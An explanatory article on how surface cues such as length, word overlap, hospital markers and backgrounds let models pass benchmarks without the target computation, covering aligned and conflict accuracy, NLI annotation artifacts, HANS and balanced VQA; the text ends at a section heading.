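# Building test sets that separate surface shortcuts from the computation under study

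## Why can a model pass a test without doing what the test is about?

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Usually they want the count to support a claim about how the model reached those answers, such as by telling true statements from false ones or by reading an X-ray. The count doesn't support that claim if some easily detected property of the questions correlates with the correct answers, because a model that relies on that property will score well whether or not it can do the harder thing.

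Most of the models discussed here are language models, programs that take in a text and compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A model can use different properties of the text to compute these probabilities, and training strengthens the use of whichever ones lower the error on the training examples.

Suppose a true-or-false quiz has 50 true statements and 50 false ones. Writers tend to add conditions to a statement to make it exactly true, so 40 of the true statements are long ("Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level, and at a lower temperature on a high mountain") and 40 of the false ones are short ("Spiders have six legs"). Someone who can't read the language of the quiz but can count words would get 80 out of 100 by marking every long statement true and every short one false.

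The quiz, with its correct answers, is a *stimulus set*, the collection of inputs that a study uses to test a model, or to fit and test a reading of its internals. The *target computation* is the operation the study wants to test for, here judging whether a statement is true. A *surface cue* is a property that one can read off the input without the target computation, such as length, token count, negation, formatting or the words two sentences share. A *shortcut* is a rule, such as "long means true", that answers from a surface cue and succeeds only because the cue correlates with the answer in the data at hand. This rule gives the right answer on 80 statements, the *aligned items*, and the wrong answer on the other 20, the *conflict items*, which are ten short truths ("Whales are mammals") and ten long falsehoods.

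### Aligned and conflict accuracy

Write q for the share of aligned items. A solver that uses only the cue gets every aligned item right and every conflict item wrong, so it scores q. For any other model,

overall accuracy = q × aligned accuracy + (1 − q) × conflict accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 95% of the aligned items right and 35% of the conflict items. On the quiz, where 80 of every 100 items are aligned (q = 0.8), it gets 76 aligned items and 7 conflict items right, for a score of 83%. On a quiz with equal numbers of aligned and conflict items, the same model scores 65%. The 18-point difference comes from the larger share of aligned items in the first quiz.

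| Solver | Aligned accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Overall, q = 0.8 | Overall, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses length only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Ignores length | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The original quiz doesn't distinguish the mixed model from the one that ignores length, but the conflict items do. The mixed model's accuracy on those items is 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so length is pulling it towards the wrong answer. If the model follows length on a fixed share of the statements and judges the rest by their content, that share equals the gap between the two accuracies, 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. On the remaining 40%, the model is right 0.35/0.40 = 87.5% of the time. Real models may not follow such a fixed split, but a model could evidently be quite good at the target computation and use it on only a minority of items.

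Correlation expresses the same agreement on another scale. Suppose "true" and "long" are coded as +1, and "false" and "short" as −1. If both variables are balanced, half +1 and half −1, each has mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is the average of their product. The product is +1 on aligned items and −1 on conflict items, so the correlation is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. It is 0.6 when q = 0.8 and zero when q = 0.5. This formula can fail when the variables are unbalanced. In a quiz where 90% of statements are true and 90% are long, with length independent of truth, the two agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) but have a correlation of zero.

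A *decorrelated set* is a stimulus set in which the named surface cues carry no information about the correct answer, either alone or in the combinations checked. For one balanced two-valued cue and balanced answers, this means q = 0.5.

Measured gaps can be as large as the one in the invented example. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to lengthen either the right option or a wrong one, without adding hints, in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, scored 60.3% on the original questions, 89.0% with the right option lengthened and 36.3% with a wrong one lengthened. The scores of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o changed far less, from 85.2% on the original questions to 89.7% with the right option lengthened and 83.3% with a wrong one lengthened.

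GPT-4o did worse when the questions involved pictures. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) showed models a photograph of a bird with four descriptions to choose from. When all four descriptions were long, GPT-4o chose correctly 71.17% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92.83% when only the correct description was long and fell to 45.17% when only the correct one was short. By the formula above, GPT-4o would score about 83% on a bird test with q = 0.8 and 69% on one with q = 0.5.

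Some of that gap may have little to do with length itself, since a long description of the right bird also lists more features to check against the photograph. The low figure is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o scored 62.83% with four short descriptions, and lengthening the three wrong ones should have made them easier to rule out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, scored 54.50% both with four short descriptions and with the three wrong ones lengthened, so the main evidence that it uses a length shortcut is its rise to 80.00% when the correct description was the long one.

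### Shortcut learning as a general account

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects failures of this sort from across machine learning and argues that they have one underlying form. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions.

Their toy case is a small network that learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorts new pictures with the same arrangement, but drops to guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. For location, the original pictures had q = 1 and no conflict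 items, so collecting more of them would never have separated location from shape. Randomly splitting one pool of data into training and test sets, the usual practice, has the same problem, because any cue in the training set also appears in the test set.

The same thing happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. They also describe image classifiers that rely on texture where people rely on shape, and language datasets in which the annotators' choice of words hints at the answer.

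Animals and students take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Educational researchers use the term "surface learning" for a student who memorises a chapter and does well on a multiple-choice exam, perhaps better than a classmate who understands the subject. In both cases the score was real, but the examiner misinterpreted it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapt the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 rule for animal behaviour, and argue that we shouldn't credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. They add that neural networks can certainly acquire such abilities, but that a good score on a dataset doesn't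 establish that one has.

### Three places where a cue does harm

A cue can appear in the data researchers use to train a model, to test it, or to fit a tool for reading its internals, and it causes a different problem in each case.

A model can learn to rely on a cue in its training data. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions in which option C was correct 75% of the time. After training, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run code, and put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label on every factual question in the training data. They then added the tag to grade-school maths problems, where searching doesn't help. The agent searched on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of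 the same problems without it. Its accuracy was almost the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a test that graded only final answers would not have revealed the unnecessary searches.

The harm a training cue does is hard to predict from q. Yang and colleagues saw little effect when they added code-related tags to maths questions, a task on which the agent barely improved during training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training data with 10% and 90% spurious examples and finds that the damage varies with the task, model size and training method. In some set-ups, accuracy held steady or rose slightly at 90%.

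A surface cue in test data doesn't change the model, but it makes the model's score a less reliable measure of the ability being tested. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They used a version that pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. A simple classifier told correct from incorrect answers 68.9% of the time using only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and its number of negations, without access to the question. Negation contributed most, which is partly to be expected, since the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

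Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to choose among the options with the question hidden. It reached 83% on the same version of TruthfulQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%. Some of this accuracy may not come from surface cues, because a language model may recognise a true sentence without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues think that world knowledge accounts for much of what models achieve from the options alone on truthfulness tests. Chandak and colleagues also caution that a model that sees the question may not use the shortcut. Their 83% shows how much of the test can be answered without the question, but finding out whether a particular model relies on a cue requires measuring that model's accuracy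 on aligned and conflict items separately.

Tests of vision have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six visual benchmarks and found that four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Some medical questions include a written case history, from which a model can legitimately infer a good deal. Their other result is more worrying. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and without access to any X-rays, it outperformed the radiologists and every frontier model they compared it with on the held-out questions.

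Describing the third place requires two more terms, *activations* and *probe*. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to the activations to predict some property of the input or output, such as whether a statement is true. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without influencing the model. Probes became a standard tool, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews their shortcomings as well as their uses, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still urges care about what to conclude from the fact that a network contains some information.

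A cue in the data used to fit a probe can make the probe's reading ambiguous without changing the model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of replies graded from cold to warm, which researchers can use to find a "warmth" direction in a model's activations. The warmest reply is longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases, almost exactly the q of the quiz, so the direction might partly encode length. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can put weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features would give 100% accuracy. This is because the fitting procedure it analyses looks for the boundary with the widest margin, and a correlated feature can widen that margin. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines some probes that their developers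 present as detecting deception, but whose fitting data in effect teach them to detect lies.

### How to read an AUROC

Probes usually return a score, and studies report how well that score ranks items. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in some papers), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) gave this interpretation for medical images, as the chance that a reader rates a diseased patient as more suspicious than a healthy one.

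If the score is word count, and three true statements have 14, 11 and 6 words while three false ones have 9, 5 and 4, there are nine true-false pairs. The 14-word and 11-word statements are longer than all three false ones, and the 6-word statement is longer than two of them, so eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. For a cue with only two values, in a quiz balanced like the one above, the AUROC is q, because a random true statement is long and a random false one short with probability q², and ties add q(1 − q), for a total of q.

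Namjoo and colleagues ran their six-feature classifier on other benchmarks, using a score where 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. It scored 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where invented answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. It scored 0.509 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score carries plenty of information, but in the opposite order. *Classification*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, points out that reversing the predictions of a worse-than-chance classifier makes it better than chance. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) fitted a truth probe only on trials where the true answer and the answer the task called for were identical (q = 1). On trials where the two were opposites, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

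## What did natural language inference teach about cues left by annotators?

Natural language inference is the task of reading two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and deciding whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows (*entailment*), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with the premise (*contradiction*), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (*neutral*). In the late 2010s many researchers treated the task as a general test of language understanding, because almost any feature of a language can affect what follows from a sentence.

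The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015, contains about 550,000 labelled pairs. People paid online, known as crowd workers, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption from Flickr and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI (MNLI) later applied the same method to premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

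### How the workers gave the answers away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers had different writing habits for each of the three labels. To write something that had to be true, they made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or an exact number to "at least three". For something that might be true, they added a detail, often a purpose, such as a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". For contradictions, they used negation (adding "nobody" to a true caption is an easy way to make it false) or an activity such as sleeping that rules out most others. Cats are also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the original photographs show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports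 that in SNLI the words "nobody is" appear only in contradictions.

Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, perhaps because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise.

SNLI's instructions to annotators probably encouraged some of these cues. The dog example above comes from those instructions, and its hypotheses contain a generic noun with "outdoors", a purpose clause, and pets on a couch. Each of these features came to predict its label in the finished corpus.

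Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts*. An item with an artifact can still be labeled correctly. "Nobody is sleeping," for example, does contradict a caption about a sleeping man. The problem is in the dataset as a whole, so checking the labels one at a time won't reveal it.

### Answering without the premise

A model that never sees the premise shouldn't do much better than one that always gives the most common label. The model without the premise is a *partial-input baseline*, a classifier that sees too little of the input to perform the target computation. Chandak and colleagues created another by hiding the question in a multiple-choice test.

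Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on the genres in the training data and 52.3% on new genres, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for always choosing the most common label.

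In 2018, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten data sets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*). The scores below are accuracies on the test set, or on the development set for MNLI.

| Data set | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
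| SPR | Templates about people and things in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Text-generating systems | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic word substitution | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced by nouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADD-1 | Adjectives added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Rules for editing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
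| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The network's gains over always guessing the most common label are largest on the two sets that crowd workers wrote, but automatic methods leave cues too. FN+ replaces a word with a supposed paraphrase, and a bad replacement can produce nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". In a sample that Poliak and colleagues read, 88% of the hypotheses that the network correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed. In SPR, the network could often rely on what words mean. "Experts were sentient" is true whatever the premise is, so a correct label reflects some knowledge of the world but no inference.

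The network gained nothing on DPR. That set starts from a sentence such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient" and replaces "they" with the right noun in one hypothesis and the wrong noun in another. Because the two hypotheses share nearly all their words, few words can favour one label. DPR also has only 3,400 pairs, which may have been too few for the network to learn a subtler cue.

These scores describe the data. To see whether full models relied on the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which fastText got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tried scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, for 86.5% overall. That model's hard-item score is far above chance, so it probably used the premise a good deal, but less than one would infer from its overall score.

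Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, used a stricter split, counting an item as hard only if all its telltale phrases pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, scored 98.9% on their easy items and 75.8% on the hard ones. Only 327 SNLI test items, about 3% of the set, counted as hard, so they had little effect on RoBERTa's overall score of 91.7%.

### HANS and the overlap heuristics

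Hypothesis-only models can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences, such as the words they share. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to look for three such shortcuts. Each one tells a model to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis has a certain form:

- **Lexical overlap:** all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor."
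- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. This rule infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced."
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This rule infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each rule gives the right answer in MNLI's training data, with the narrower cases included in the broader counts:

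| Rule | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 0.89 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 0.95 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 0.95 |

A model may not learn much about word order even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by learning one more rule about negation.

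These counts also help explain why ordinary testing missed the problem. The 261 exceptions make up 0.07% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. On a test set with the same proportions, a model could always follow the overlap rule, get everything else right, and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

Exceptions to the rules make up half of HANS. For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each template, for 30,000 in all. In one template, the premise has the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", and the hypothesis consists of the second noun and the verb. They kept the categories separate, so no lexical-overlap item is also a subsequence item, and no subsequence item is also a constituent item.

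They also controlled for two other explanations of failure. A model might reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read, so they chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in either role. And a model can't fairly be expected to interpret "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" if it has only seen "believed" with a simple object, so they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test item requires.

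They then tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical parse of the sentence, and BERT is a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Not entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
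|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

Most of the scores in the last column are below 10%. The models date from 2019, but their results still show clearly how an average can mislead. BERT's six HANS scores average 55%, which looks like guessing, but splitting them by label shows that BERT nearly always answered "entailment".

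The items are fairly hard for people, too. Crowd workers got 76% right, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded about half of the workers for failing simple control questions, and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers scored about the same on entailed items (75%) as on the others (77%), so the overlap rules probably don't explain their mistakes.

BERT got 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet other work had shown that BERT could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subject from object. McCoy and colleagues therefore put most of the blame on the training data, MNLI, which did little to make BERT use that ability. Model design also has some effect, since SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on subsequences and constituents after training on the same pairs.

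### Training against the cues

McCoy and colleagues next retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new items from the HANS templates, an addition of about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored almost 100% on every part of HANS, and BERT's MNLI accuracy stayed about the same (84.4% against 84.1%). DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right, as expected of a model that can't represent word order.

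The near-perfect scores could mean that BERT had learned to use sentence structure, or only that it had memorised thirty templates. To find out, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training data and tested the models on those. BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100%, even though it hadn't seen that template. But when the extra data included passives only with the non-entailment label, its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed", from data meant to remove the old ones.

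The extra training also improved BERT's performance on an outside test about comparisons, which used different vocabulary. Accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So the training generalized beyond the templates, though much less than one would expect from the HANS scores alone.

Other methods try to discount cues in the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues removed SNLI training items that contained telltale phrases. One model trained on the remaining 44% of the data scored 61.5% on their hard items, compared with 58.9% when trained on all of it. Its accuracy on the easy items fell from 97.2% to 86.4%, so the gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at the easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues had pointed out that filtering can also create new cues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes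 the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggested balancing the cues across labels instead, which later researchers tried to do with statistical tests on single words and with hand-edited pairs.

Another method, *product of experts*, keeps all the items but gives less weight to those that a deliberately limited model, such as a hypothesis-only one, can label easily. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) describes a version in which the weight is roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is the probability that the hypothesis-only model assigns to its top label. The weight is 1 when that model is certain and 5.2 when it is evenly split between three labels. SNLI accuracy barely changed (89.1% against 89.3%), and agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from about 50% to 45%. The evidence is weak, partly because the paper gives two different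 accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. A drawback of the formula is that it ignores whether the hypothesis-only model is right, so it also gives less weight to conflict items, even though those items could best train a model not to rely on the cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, instead balanced cues across labels, as Gururangan and colleagues had suggested. They had a language model propose surface patterns, kept the ones that models trained on MNLI relied on, and drew equal numbers of training items with and without each pattern for every label. Further training based on these groups raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points.

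### How newer language models do

Chat models can attempt HANS without being trained on MNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models, mostly from 2023, on 3,000 HANS items for each rule. GPT-4 scored at least 95.8% on the entailed items for every rule. On non-entailed items it scored 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequences and 80.0% for constituents. These scores are much higher than BERT's, but the last two are still well below GPT-4's scores on entailed items. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a small open model, was much closer to BERT, scoring 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8% on the non-entailed items for the same three rules.

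Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4's score on non-entailed constituent items to 94.0% but lowered its score on non-entailed subsequence items to 61.3%.

Yuan and colleagues also tried putting three solved MNLI examples in the prompt. LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy hardly changed on ordinary MNLI items (57.7% before, 57.8% after), but on HANS it fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on non-entailed overlap items and rose from 66.9% to 100% on entailed ones.

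Another model, ChatGLM3-6B, scored 100% on every kind of entailed HANS item and 0% on every kind of non-entailed item when given the examples. Its MNLI accuracy was 35.6%, about what a model would get by answering "entailment" every time, so it may have been giving that answer regardless of overlap. All HANS items have complete overlap, so HANS alone can't distinguish a model that follows overlap from one that always answers "entailment".

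HANS has been public since 2019, so models might also have memorised it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) looked for eight-token sequences from HANS in the data they used to train two Llama-style models, and found almost none. This search would catch copied items, but not other sentences built on similar patterns.

The models in these studies are far weaker than today's, but newer models still have trouble with sentence structure on related tests. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. When the sentences described plausible events, Anthropic's Claude answered 18.0% of the hard questions at complexity level 6 correctly, and 58.8% with extended reasoning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that shared words still strongly influence models'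 internal representations. Even models trained specifically to compare meanings had difficulty when two sentences used mostly the same words but differed in a detail.

### When language models write the data

Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had three models follow the original SNLI instructions to write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on human-written SNLI, 86% on Mistral 7B's version, 91% on Llama-2 70B's and 96% on GPT-4's.

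GPT-4's labels were at least as good as the workers'. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the ones they checked, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. But GPT-4's hypotheses were much more repetitive than a crowd's, and "swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of its contradictions. All three models also reused words from the examples in the instructions. A classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's (88%) than on the workers' own (72%), so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same cues, and more consistently.

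A follow-up by Proebsting and Poliak (2025), *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, restricted a classifier to the ten most informative words. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 60% on each model-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the models' output unfiltered, so careful selection might produce better data.

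Some developers of new inference sets now check for artifacts themselves. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. This is encouraging, but a model that mostly answers "neutral" when it has no premise would also score low. Training a classifier on the set's own hypotheses, as in 2018, would be a stricter check. No hypothesis-only test can rule out a shortcut based on overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

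## What did computer vision teach about setting cues against each other?

Image classifiers pick up cues from their data much as inference models do, but cues are easier to separate in a picture than in a sentence. Researchers can paste an object onto a new background, or keep an animal's outline and replace its skin, and see how the classifier responds. The several methods they have tried sometimes lead to conflicting conclusions about what the same network relies on.

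### Hospitals and backgrounds

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained the classifier described earlier, which learned to recognise hospitals. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

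The trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score is higher because, in roughly three out of four pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH, so the network can rank the pair correctly by hospital alone. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815, which is well below its pooled score but about the same as its score on the Mount Sinai images.

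Zech and colleagues then varied the cue directly. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 positive X-rays, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap is large.

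Masking the cue would have been much harder than equalising the rates, because the metal token was only one sign of the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Equalising disease rates between hospitals doesn't always solve the problem. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on four X-ray collections and measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each of two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered the worst of these four accuracies in 43% of comparisons, even though the test included that hospital. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where this happened, accuracy rose on the aligned items, where guessing by hospital gives the right answer, and fell on the conflict items, where it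 gives the wrong one. Equalising the rates often helped, but sometimes left the worst group worse off than training on one hospital alone.

The background is an obvious cue in everyday photographs. Geirhos and colleagues' review of shortcut learning describes a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured this dependence with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

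One of their test sets used backgrounds from a random class, and another used backgrounds from the object's own class. The second set is a control, because cutting and pasting can itself reduce accuracy. After training on the nine classes, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 96.3% on the original photographs, 89.9% with new backgrounds from the same class, and 75.6% with random ones. The 14.3-point gap between the last two scores is a better estimate of the background's effect than the 20.7-point drop from the original photographs. With the object removed, the network still classified 43.6% of images correctly, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

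Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on the randomly pasted images, where the background carries no information about the class. Its accuracy was 17.3 points higher than an ordinary network's on random backgrounds, and 22.3 points higher when every background came from one particular wrong class. It did somewhat worse on the original photographs, where the background helps.

Newer models still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to almost unrelated. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points over this range, with a downward trend in all 35 models they tested. These included CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and vision transformers, a more recent design than ResNet-50. The trend is an average, and on a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings than of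 nature, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

### One question, two pictures

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph. In the original VQA dataset, a popular benchmark, the questions contained a cue to the answers. People wrote them while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. A model could score 87% on questions that began "Do you see a" by always answering "yes", without using the picture or the rest of the question.

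To counter this cue, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) balanced the answers within each question in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. Balancing "yes" and "no" only across the whole dataset wouldn't remove the cue, because questions beginning "Is there a clock" could still nearly always have the answer "yes" if other questions nearly always had the answer "no". They showed a worker the question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten more people then answered the question for the new photograph. VQA 2.0, the resulting dataset, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

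A model that ignores the pictures has to give the same answer for both photographs, so it can't get both right. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already tried the idea on clipart scenes, where workers could change the picture until the answer flipped. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out that always giving the usual answer on such yes/no pairs gets about half the items right but no complete pairs.

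Goyal and colleagues found that the accuracy of a network given only the questions dropped from 48.2% on the old data to 41.4% on the new, balanced data. MCB, which won a 2016 competition on the task, dropped from 60.4% to 54.2%, but recovered to 59.1% when trained on the balanced data.

Another model answered correctly for both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs, and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. After training on the balanced data, it answered correctly for both in 17.7% of pairs, but still gave the same answer for both in 49.4%.

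The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24, often because the object was small or the alternative, such as a banana that isn't yellow, was rare. For about 9%, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original.

### Shape against texture

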